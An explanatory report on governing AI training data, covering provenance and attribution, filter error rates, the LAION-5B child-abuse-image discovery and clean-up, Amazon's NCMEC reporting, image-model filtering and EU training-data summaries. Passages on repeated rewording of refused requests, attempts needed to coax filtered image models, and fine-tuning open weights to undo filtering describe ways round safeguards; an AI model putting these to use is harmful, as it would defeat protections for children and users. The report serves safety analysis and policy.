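# Training data governance for large AI models: provenance, attribution and safety filtering

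## How data becomes a model, and where it can be checked

Training data is the text, images, sound and video from which a developer builds an AI model. The largest models use trillions of words and billions of pictures, mostly from the public web, and the people who wrote the words or appear in the pictures rarely know that these were used. Governing training data means deciding what may go into a model, keeping a record of it, and keeping dangerous or illegal material out. Authors and publishers care because the material may be theirs, regulators because some of it is unlawful to hold, and safety researchers because a model trained on hazardous knowledge can pass it on.

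A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights, and even a model of modest size has tens of billions of them. Training software starts the parameters at arbitrary values, feeds the model example text, compares its predictions with what actually came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. After hundreds of thousands of these shifts, the model can write, translate and program.

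### Where the data comes from

European law now requires developers to publish an outline of their sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a seven-page form covering the company's flagship model. OpenAI ticked the top size bracket for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, a regularly updated copy of the web that anyone can download. OpenAI also collected data with its own crawler, GPTBot, which it states respects robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner tells crawlers which pages to avoid. Other material came through partnerships, but when asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than "Yes" or "No". The training data also included conversations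 with ChatGPT and Codex, except where users had opted out, and examples that OpenAI had professionals write to represent office work.

The remaining source is synthetic data, which another AI model generates. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the generators, along with specialised models that it does not name, some of them from other companies. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a developer's safety report on a release) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a similar but much shorter account, listing public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. Synthetic data adds a step to tracing provenance. Even when a document is known to come from GPT-5.5, finding what shaped it requires looking at the data used to train GPT-5.5.

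### From web pages to parameters

The steps between source and model are easiest to follow where a developer has published all of them, as the Allen Institute for AI did for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team started with 252.6 billion web documents. The team first dropped pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Next it removed exact duplicates by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that a program computes from each text, which left 12.8 billion. A looser comparison caught near-copies and left 9.8 billion, and removing long passages that recur from page to page left 9.7 billion. Classifiers (models that sort items into categories) then gave each document one of 24 topics and a quality score, and the team drew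 its training mix from the resulting 480 bins with a preference for the better ones.

The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those at the start. Papers, code and reference works brought the total to 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. The team also chose how much of each source to include. Its pool held 137 billion tokens of GitHub code, but the final mix held 409 billion because it included much of the code several times.

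Nearly all of this sorting was meant to improve quality rather than remove harmful text. Developers who filter for harm do so in the same pipeline. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, describes cleaning web data with deduplication, two models that filter for quality, and a small classifier for text that the developer's policy prohibits.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, then trains the model on the mix. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, this took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, including two short extra stages on selected data. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The Olmo team used worked examples, many of them synthetic, then pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning, in which software rewards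 the model for answers that pass a check. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the same sequence for general-purpose models and notes that synthetic data is making post-training less labour-intensive. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining but has a large effect on how the model behaves, so an inventory that lists data by volume is a poor guide to which data mattered. Fine-tuning works the same way on a smaller dataset, and anyone can do it to an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download.

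Pretraining loses the link between a model and the individual documents it learned from. Each update to the 32-billion-parameter model used a batch of 8 million tokens, or some 5,000 documents at an average of about 1,500 tokens each. The software combined the corrections from all of these documents into a single change to the parameters. It repeated this between 650,000 and 700,000 times, each time starting from the result of the previous update. As a result, no parameter corresponds to a single document, and the finished file does not record which text changed which parameter. A model can store a passage closely enough to reproduce it, especially if the passage occurs many times in the corpus, which researchers call memorisation. But a memorised passage carries no label with its source, and most documents leave no such recognisable trace.

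### Four questions about a model's data

Once the parameters have absorbed the data, "what is this model's data?" splits into questions that need different evidence.

Provenance covers where each piece of data came from, how the developer obtained it and what the developer did to it. This has to be recorded before or during training, since nobody can reconstruct it from the weights. Few developers do so in full. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) notes that many "open" models come with weights but without the exact data mixture, the filtering pipeline or the sources that the developer rejected. Developers of closed models disclose even less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of developers' disclosures, found that the average score had fallen from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, with training data among the most opaque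 subjects. Stanford CRFM's results page for the index, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, shows low marks for data in all three editions since 2023.

Attribution concerns a single output, and the word covers two claims that people often confuse. If a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres, an astronomy page with that figure supports the answer whether or not the model trained on it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls this corroborative attribution. Contributive attribution is the claim that a particular training source led the model to the answer, and the direct way to test it is to remove the source, retrain the model and see what changes. A source can support an answer without contributing to it, or contribute without supporting it. Methods that estimate contribution, such as influence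 functions, sometimes flag training documents that have no visible connection with the output's content.

In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) ran the removal test on a small model for tabular data, which was affordable to retrain. They trained it on 5,000 synthetic tasks with fully recorded origins, ranked the tasks by estimated influence, deleted the top 5 per cent and retrained. Accuracy on real datasets, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by 0.013, against 0.002 (give or take 0.004) when they deleted tasks at random. The estimates had therefore identified tasks with a real but small effect. However, the influence rankings matched the recorded origins only weakly, picking out tasks of the matching type with a score of 0.55 to 0.62 on the same scale. Even a complete provenance record therefore does not settle attribution. The removal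 test is also impractical for large models. Ettinger and colleagues put the whole Olmo 3 effort for the 32-billion-parameter model at about 56 days and $2.75 million, and removing one document in 3.87 billion would almost certainly change the model less than the random variation between two runs.

A training-data filter removes material before the model learns from it, while an inference-time filter separately checks requests or answers when the finished model is in use. Bengio and colleagues place the inference-time filter at the stage where a developer combines the model with other software into a product. The two filters can use much the same technology. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a conference on openness and AI safety called the Columbia Convening, recommends using a slower and stronger classifier on training data, where nobody is waiting for a reply,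 than on live traffic. Its example is a 27-billion-parameter model offline and a 1-billion-parameter model in production.

The two kinds of filter differ in who can undo them. A training-data filter affects the weights themselves, so its effect is present in every copy of the model. An inference-time filter is separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals a closed one can run it without the filter. The developer can also change an inference-time filter overnight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, lists a relaxed threshold or a replacement classifier among the changes that can make an audit out of date.

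### Declaration, testable evidence, proof

An answer to any of these questions is worth as much as the support behind it, and that support comes in three strengths.

The weakest evidence about training data is a developer's declaration. It may be detailed, sincere and even legally required, but outsiders have to take it on trust. OpenAI's form for GPT-6 Astra consists entirely of declarations. In it, OpenAI dates the collection of crawled data from "approximately March 2013", more than two years before the company was founded in December 2015. There may be a simple explanation, such as OpenAI counting older archives with its own crawl, but readers cannot check this from the form. They also cannot check OpenAI's assurance that filtering removed illegal content, which is given without an error rate.

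Evidence is stronger when outsiders can test it. Anyone can search a published dataset, count its contents and look for material that should not be there. The Olmo 3 release includes such a dataset, but it is a reconstruction of the data the team sampled during training, so users of the dataset still have to trust that it matches the run. Outsiders have less to work with when a model is closed, but they can try to make it reproduce a text or use membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data. Inference-time filters are the easiest to probe, since anyone with an account can send requests and count refusals.

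The strongest support for a developer's claim about its training data is a proof that would convince someone who assumes the developer would cheat if it could. It would show that the model's parameters resulted from running a specific training program on exactly the stated dataset, and it would be checked using cryptography or hardware that signs a record of what it ran. The proof could establish which documents were used without showing that any of them was lawful or harmless.

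*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits on a similar scale of four levels, but it rates an auditor's confidence in a whole company, while the three strengths apply to a single claim. At the lowest level, an auditor has a few weeks, access to query the models, and the company's written statements, including attestations about how it trained the models. This amounts to a declaration with some testing added. The next level adds samples of training logs and subsets of the training data. Audits at these two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. The top level, described as "treaty-grade", requires continuous verification that can detect active deception. The early pilots have been at the lowest level.

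### What a filter's error rates come to

A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly removes or blocks. Because harmful items are rare, a filter with high recall and a low false positive rate can still remove or block more harmless items than harmful ones.

In a corpus of 1 billion documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, a filter with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate would catch 95,000 hazardous documents and miss 5,000. It would also remove 1 per cent of the 999.9 million harmless documents, about 10 million, so fewer than one in a hundred of the documents it removed would be hazardous.

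If a second filter of the same quality checks only the documents the first one flagged, and only those flagged by both are deleted, the number of harmless documents lost falls to 1 per cent of 10 million, about 100,000. But the second filter also clears 5 per cent of the 95,000 hazardous documents the first one caught. Those 4,750 return to the corpus, which already contains the 5,000 that the first filter missed, so 9,750 hazardous documents remain. Running the second filter on the documents that passed the first, and deleting anything either filter flags, leaves fewer hazardous documents but removes more harmless ones.

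| Arrangement | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| One filter | 5,000 | about 10 million |
| Delete only if both filters flag | 9,750 | about 100,000 |
| Delete if either filter flags | 250 | about 20 million |

If two filters each have recall *R* and false positive rate *F*, and their errors are independent, deleting only the documents that both flag gives a combined recall of *R*² and a combined false positive rate of *F*². In practice, the errors are seldom fully independent. For example, a list of dangerous words may flag a harmless paper on vaccine design, and a classifier that has learned from similar words may flag it too. If the two filters made exactly the same mistakes, adding the second would change nothing.

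Real pipelines remove a document only when both the blocklist and the classifier flag it, partly to save money. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), an experiment in removing knowledge relevant to biological weapons, a list of blocked terms flagged suspect documents and a classifier then decided which to remove. Because the classifier processed only the flagged documents, it used an estimated 0.83 per cent of the computation needed to train the model.

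The harm from false positives depends on which pages are lost. Ten million pages is only 1 per cent of this imaginary corpus, and the Olmo team discarded some 96 per cent of its web documents before choosing any for training. But a filter for biological hazards is much more likely to wrongly remove a microbiology textbook than a recipe, so a model can lose a good part of a legitimate subject even when the overall rate is 1 per cent.

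The same arithmetic applies to requests at inference. If 100,000 of a billion requests are harmful, a filter with these rates lets 5,000 of them through and refuses 10 million legitimate ones. Because each false positive denies someone an answer, developers are pushed towards much lower false positive rates in use than they might accept when cleaning data. People can also reword a refused harmful request and try again, whereas the documents in a corpus stay the same. If each rewording had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting through, fourteen attempts would give a better than even chance of success.

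## LAION-5B: illegal images in a published dataset, and the image models trained on it

In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. Developers used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models that generate images from text. In December 2023 a researcher at Stanford showed that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although LAION had tried to filter it out. He could do this only because the list was public, and outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial image models in the same way.

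### What LAION published

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built the list from Common Crawl, the public copy of the web that OpenAI also names in its summary for GPT-6 Astra. Their software collected images that came with alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. It discarded images with very short descriptions or very small files, then used CLIP, an OpenAI model, to check whether each description fitted its picture. CLIP converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers called embeddings, which lie close together when a sentence describes a picture well. This check removed about 90 per cent of some 50 billion images. Of those that remained, 2.32 billion had English captions, 2.26 billion had captions in other languages, and 1.27 billion had text in no clear language, often the name of a product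 or place.

Each entry in the published files gives an image's web address rather than the image itself, along with its caption, its size, a score for how well the caption fits, and an estimate of how likely the image is to be "not safe for work", which mostly means sexual. Anyone who wants to train a model on the list has to download the images from the original sites. People who do this a year apart get different collections, because pages disappear in the meantime.

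During collection, LAION used CLIP to look for images that seemed illegal and dropped them. It kept legal sexual material but tagged it, so researchers could study it and other users could leave it out. The tag covered about 3 per cent of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that harmful images were likely to get past their filters, and advised people to use the dataset only for academic research.

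LAION's staff had some idea of the risk. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) quotes a 2021 chat in which LAION's lead engineer told a researcher that the team had tried to remove illegal images but could not guarantee it had caught them all. In August 2022 somebody reported a suspicious entry on Hugging Face, the website that hosted the list. An engineer who had worked on LAION-5B answered seven months later. The link was dead by then, but he removed the entry because of its caption.

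### Searching for pictures that researchers may not see

Most American institutions are not allowed to view CSAM, even to verify it. David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, therefore needed a way to find the images without looking at them. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), he combined two kinds of hash matching with a similarity search and a classifier.

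Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known material. A cryptographic hash identifies an exact file, and changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a resized or recompressed copy still has a similar hash. Child-protection organisations keep lists of both kinds so that others can recognise an image that an analyst has already classified.

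Thiel described his procedure in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. He began with the entries that LAION had tagged as most likely to be unsafe, and sent their URLs to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches an image and checks its perceptual hash. In the first segment he scanned, part of the multilingual list, PhotoDNA recognised 27 images, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Thiel passed the URLs of matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose analysts can legally view the images. He then used the matches they confirmed as starting points for a nearest-neighbour search, which uses the embeddings to find similar entries. The search produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates for PhotoDNA.

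For pictures that PhotoDNA did not recognise, he used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety non-profit, and sent the highest-scoring ones to C3P. He also compared cryptographic hashes in the dataset's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of such material in the United States.

Each method has a different blind spot:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
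|---|---|---|
| Perceptual hash matching | Known images, including slightly altered copies | Images that no analyst has catalogued, and images no longer online |
| Cryptographic hash matching | Exact copies of known images, even after the original has gone offline | Any copy with the smallest change |
| Nearest-neighbour search | Entries that resemble confirmed ones | Images unlike any confirmed one |
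| Classifier | Images that no analyst has catalogued | Images it misjudges, and images no longer online |

Thiel recalled that PhotoDNA accepted about five requests a second by default. Checking all 5.85 billion entries at that rate would have taken 37 years, so he had to choose which entries to check.

He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008. At least one method had flagged each of the other 2,218, but no outside analyst had confirmed them, and some may be harmless. Suspected instances made up about one entry in 1.8 million, so a random sample of a million entries would more likely than not contain none, which helps to explain why earlier searches found nothing. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist had written that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images in the list without finding any.

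Thiel thought his count was too low. About 30 per cent of the addresses he checked were already dead, and he expected illegal images to disappear faster than other images. Based on the dead links, he told Hendrix that the true number was probably at least 30 per cent higher. His "gut feeling" was that it was two to five times what he had found.

### What the re-release repaired

LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, just before Stanford published its findings. In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) complains that it learned of the findings from a journalist one day before they came out, though Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is partly fair, since a security researcher who finds a flaw in software would normally tell its maker first. But LAION could have run much of the same search before releasing the dataset. Thiel told Hendrix that working with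 a child-safety organisation would have let LAION remove every known illegal image during collection.

If LAION had deleted only the bad links, anyone with an old copy could have compared it with the new one and found the links to abuse images. Thiel had given up on simple deletion for this reason. LAION instead removed many other entries at the same time, so that the few illegal links are hidden among tens of millions of others. The "research" version drops about 65 million entries that had both a high score for unsafe content and suspicious words in the caption. A second version, "research-safe", drops some 176 million, including most of the sexual material. LAION gives the size of the new dataset as 5.5 billion pairs, but these removals do not account for the whole reduction.

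To find the illegal links, LAION compared cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images with lists from C3P, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, a British organisation that finds and reports CSAM) and Thiel, so nobody at LAION had to open a link. It had computed the hashes in early 2023 so that users could detect images swapped after publication.

C3P's list of 14 million hashes produced 1,129 matches, the IWF's list of 2.2 million produced 18, and Thiel's list of 3,114 produced 1,714. These add up to 2,861, but LAION reports removing 2,236 links. It does not explain the difference, but presumably the lists overlap. The IWF was LAION's partner before the scandal, and if LAION had relied on the IWF's list alone, it would have removed less than 1 per cent of the links it eventually removed. Whether a dataset appears clean after hash matching therefore depends heavily on whose list was used.

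LAION's figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on links to images that its partners had catalogued by July 2024, and some of those links were certainly dead. It excludes uncatalogued images and altered copies, which cryptographic hashes cannot match. LAION calls the figure a "strict upper bound" and says that it refutes claims of many thousands of illegal links, but Thiel's estimate included uncatalogued images, so the two figures conflict less directly than LAION suggests. LAION also subtracts Thiel's 1,008 validated images from its total to infer that about 1,228 of its matches are dead. That would follow only if Thiel had found and validated every live match, and he searched only part of the list.

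LAION guarantees only that the new release has no link whose recorded hash was on the partners' lists in July 2024. Outsiders can check the number of entries and the tags, but they cannot repeat the matching without the lists, which the organisations share only with selected partners. LAION also removed links from a set of 399 that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. Those pictures were legal, and matching against lists of abuse images would not have found them.

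### Copies and trained models

LAION could correct its own files but not other people's copies. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the actual data in an open dataset of this kind. LAION asked everyone with a copy to delete it or clean it by comparing it with the new version, but it cannot make them do so and has no record of who they are.

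Smaller datasets made from LAION-5B raise the same difficulty. In the Hugging Face thread *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, mattmdjaga asked whether LAION had filtered one of them for illegal images. A LAION member replied that he believed a filter for sexual content had been applied as far as possible, and that he did not think LAION had access to all of NCMEC's hashes. When LAION announced the re-release, it promised to apply the stricter filter to all its derived datasets, but mattmdjaga had no way to tell from the files whether this one had been filtered.

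Models trained on the dataset were a bigger problem, because deleting a link from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from the picture. Thiel estimated that by the end of 2023 people had built thousands of models on Stable Diffusion 1.5, many of them specialised in explicit images. When LAION announced the cleaned list in August 2024, Thiel welcomed it and asked for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before, the company Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face, though copies on private computers still worked. Runway described the removal as the planned retirement of models it no longer maintained.

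It is harder to say how much the illegal images contributed to what these models can do. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on subsets of LAION-5B, and Stability AI, which released several versions, told 404 Media that it had used a filtered subset. Nobody has published a count of the illegal images that were in those subsets and still online when the developers downloaded them. A model can also combine subjects it learned separately, so one trained on adult sexual images and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce abuse images without having trained on any. Thiel acknowledges this but argues that the illegal images probably still had some influence, and that repeated copies were a particular concern because they could reinforce the likeness of specific victims.

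No one has tested this directly by retraining Stable Diffusion without the illegal images and comparing the two models. Victims would still object to their images being in the dataset, whatever such a test showed. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, told 404 Media that it matters enormously to victims to keep their images off every part of the internet, including out of datasets.

### Amazon's private search

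Amazon searched its data for child sexual abuse material before training and removed what it found. In 2025 it flagged hundreds of thousands of items in data gathered for its models and reported them to NCMEC, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Amazon did better than LAION at keeping the material out of models, but it gave no information about where the material came from, so investigators could not use the reports to find perpetrators or protect victims.

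The reports also misled the public for six months. NCMEC's form has a single checkbox for generative AI, which companies tick for anything from an illegal image produced by a model to an old photograph in a training set. NCMEC received 67,000 reports with an AI component in all of 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. Newspapers and politicians interpreted the increase as a surge in AI-generated abuse images. About 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon.

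In January 2026 Amazon told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. Its software had compared training data with hashes of known images of real victims. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who studies the reporting system, calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78 per cent of the AI-related reports in that half-year therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images. She blames both Amazon and the form. She had learned from interviews in early 2025 that companies used the checkbox in different ways, and NCMEC also knew this.

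Not all of the 380,000 reports involved illegal images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* quotes Amazon's statement to Bloomberg that it had deliberately chosen an "over-inclusive threshold", which produced "a high percentage of false positives". Amazon said that about 99.97 per cent of the reports came from scanning "non-proprietary training data", but did not name the datasets. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports included neither the file in question nor its hash, and that it had learned of the false positives only a week earlier. An NCMEC official called the reports "inactionable".

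A loose threshold makes sense for filtering training data, because losing a harmless picture barely affects a developer, while keeping an illegal one is serious. It makes much less sense for reporting, because each false alarm takes up the time of people who look for children in danger. Amazon could have removed everything above a low threshold and reported only the strong matches, or had people review the doubtful ones. American law gives companies little guidance here. It requires them to report apparent CSAM once they know of it, but NCMEC notes that they have no duty to search for it and that the law does not specify what a report must contain.

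Outsiders know less about Amazon's data than about LAION's, even though Amazon filtered more thoroughly. Thiel could publish a method and a count for LAION-5B, and other organisations could dispute them. Everything known about the number of true matches in Amazon's data, the sources and the removal comes from the company's own declaration.

### Early filters for image models

LAION and Amazon were trying to remove illegal images. Many developers also remove legal ones, hoping that a model will be unable to generate what it was not trained on. OpenAI did this for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator, which it trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how OpenAI trained classifiers to recognise graphic violence and sexual content, starting from a few hundred examples of each. People then labelled difficult images to improve the classifiers,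 using flagged images to reduce false positives and images similar to those the classifiers had missed to reduce false negatives.

OpenAI set its filters' final threshold to favour recall over accuracy. It reasoned that a developer can add to what a model has learned more easily than remove it. The filters removed about 5 per cent of the dataset, and most of those pictures broke none of OpenAI's rules. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier model, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit or violent material when asked for it.

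The filtered model also drew fewer women. When OpenAI asked for a picture of a chief executive, the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered one produced almost only men. This was because filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14 per cent and of "man" by only 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that web pictures show women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that its classifiers might have added further bias.

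To correct the skew, OpenAI gave the remaining pictures different weights in training. It trained another small classifier to guess whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered data. If the classifier put the chance of "unfiltered" at 80 per cent, pictures of that type were four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), so the picture got four times the usual weight. The weights reduced the changes for "man" and "woman" to about 1 per cent. Weighting cannot bring back a type of picture that the filter has removed completely.

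OpenAI filtered the training data for the next model, DALL·E 3, less drastically. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that the company relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This gave it more training data and reduced the bias against pictures of women. OpenAI also used separate classifiers to check requests and finished pictures. It could loosen the data filter because nobody could download the model and run it without these classifiers.

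OpenAI's work on DALL·E 2 also gives some support to Thiel's concern about repeated images. When the company generated pictures for 50,000 captions from its training set, a few hundred were copies of the originals, all of which had many near-duplicates in the data. After OpenAI removed near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, it found no copies in the same test. The copied pictures were nearly all simple graphics rather than photographs, so the result does not show how often a model would reproduce a photograph of a person.

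Stability AI had a harder choice with Stable Diffusion, because anyone could download it. For version 2.0, in late 2022, it filtered the training images using a strict threshold on LAION's scores for sexual content, which also removed many harmless pictures of people. It loosened the threshold in version 2.1 soon afterwards. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) cites other researchers' findings that the 2.x models can still produce explicit images. The stricter filtering also had little effect on people who preferred the lightly filtered version 1.5, which stayed in circulation. Stanford's report called version 1.5 the most popular model for generating explicit imagery.

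### Removing children from the training data

If a model can combine sexual content with pictures of children, removing either from its training data should prevent this. Thorn and other child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual material, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu and colleagues tested whether this works. They removed children rather than sexual content because "a person under 18" is easier to define.

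To find a suitable filter, the researchers first compared more than 20 automatic methods on images that people had labelled. Some methods estimated age from faces, some searched captions for words, and others questioned a model that can interpret images. The best combination had a recall of 93.9 per cent on one dataset, but a false positive rate of 35 per cent. On a second dataset, the best had a recall of 92.4 per cent and a false positive rate of 13.3 per cent. Automatically labelling a dataset the size of LAION one image at a time would take between 10 and 476 years, depending on the method, though a developer with many chips could shorten this.

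The team then applied one filter to both datasets. It removed 27 per cent of the pictures from each, far more than the share that showed children. Even so, an estimated 9,800 pictures of children remained among the 2.3 million in the smaller dataset, and about 519,000 among the 34 million in the larger one.

To measure the effect, Creţu and colleagues trained image generators from scratch on the filtered and unfiltered versions of each dataset. Each pair had the same design, starting values and order of training, so the filter was the main difference between them. The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test for CSAM itself, so they used a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognisable a person is and how old they seem, and the training data included many adults wearing them. Human raters judged whether each picture showed what the researchers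 had asked for and estimated the child's age.

The researchers measured security by the number of attempts a user needs to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. At a success rate of one in four, a user needs 11 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Halving the rate raises this only to 23. A filter would have to reduce the rate to about three in a million to raise it to a million attempts.

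The filters fell far short of that. They made the target picture harder to produce, but a user still needed at most 12 attempts to have a high probability of getting one. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that filtering added up to about ten attempts. The children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from the unfiltered models, which could matter to someone seeking images of young children, but the filtered models could still draw children.

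For open-weight models, a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary photographs of children removed even this protection. The filtered models then needed roughly as many attempts as the unfiltered ones, and most of the age difference was gone. Fine-tuning could also enable a model trained without any images of children to generate them, so a perfect filter would not have solved the problem. Creţu and colleagues argue that a defence for open-weight models should make such a change require about as many resources as training a new model, which none of the filters they tested did.

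The filtered models also got worse at unrelated requests. They had trouble drawing playgrounds, and their pictures of women and mothers showed older women. As with DALL·E 2, removing one subject from the training data changed how the models drew others that often appear alongside it. A much broader filter can block a subject more effectively, but the model loses more abilities. OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE on data without any people, and its researchers could not get it to draw a person, but few users would want an image generator with that limit.

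The study is an imperfect guide to commercial products. It used Stable Diffusion's design but trained on at most about 34 million pictures, whereas Stable Diffusion's developers drew on a dataset of billions, and it tested the models without the inference-time filters that companies add to hosted generators. The researchers also discuss as a limitation that success with glasses may not reliably predict success with sexual content. However, they expect models trained on larger datasets to be easier to misuse, because the same filter leaves more pictures of children in a larger dataset and the models generalise better.

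Ana-Maria Creţu, who led the study, told Koltermann that companies should test their safeguards against realistic attackers and publish the results. Many companies say they support the child-safety recommendations, but they have not disclosed which measures they use or how well those measures work.

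## The European Union's public summaries of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train it. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The requirement is a compromise between full public access, as with LAION's list of images, and none, as with Amazon's training data. The company writes the summary itself, so the public still relies on the company's own account. But the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can fine a company for publishing a poor summary or none.

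### What developers have to disclose

The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Their summaries for these older models may leave out information that is unavailable or would take disproportionate effort to recover, as long as they explain why. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of open-weight models are not exempt.

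The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its instructions. They cover all content used at any stage of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, whether or not copyright protects it. They exclude documents that a model only looks up while answering a request.

| Part of the form | What the developer must give | What it may keep to itself |
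|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three bands per medium. Text: under 1 billion tokens, up to 10 trillion, or more. Images: under 1 million, up to 1 billion, or more. Audio and video: under 10,000 hours, up to 1 million, or more | Exact sizes and the proportions of the mix |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" one, and a general description of the others | Names of the smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders, and for which media | Names of the licensors |
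| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, and a general description of the others | Names of the others |
| Crawled data | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | The other domains, and all individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it trained on conversations or on data from its other products, and which products | Amounts |
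| Synthetic data | Names of the generating models that are on the market, and information about any others | The data itself |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned print or of examples that hired people wrote | Amounts |
| Opt-outs | How it respected rightsholders' refusals | Error rates |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it removed such content | Technical details and error rates |

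A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data the developer used in that medium. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. At roughly 100,000 tokens per book, a public collection of nearly 3 million books could fall below it, and the developer would only have to describe the collection in general terms.

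There is a similar cut-off for websites. A developer ranks the domains it crawled by how much content it took from each, and lists the top tenth. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator with a small portfolio site would probably be left out. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell such people on request whether they scraped a given domain. Developers do not have to list domains whose content they obtained through Common Crawl, because it counts as a public dataset.

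The Commission's instructions are inconsistent about the list of domains. They twice describe it as a summary in "narrative form", but the form calls for domain names, such as "example.com", and suggests attaching them as a file. The Commission's *General FAQ* also refers to a list. A developer that prefers to describe its sources in words can cite the instructions, though the form seems clear enough that names are required.

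The AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but it will not assess individual works or verify whether the developer trained on particular content. Copyright and data protection law still determine whether the developer obtained its data lawfully. A novelist who thinks a model was trained on her book therefore has to turn to mediation or the courts.

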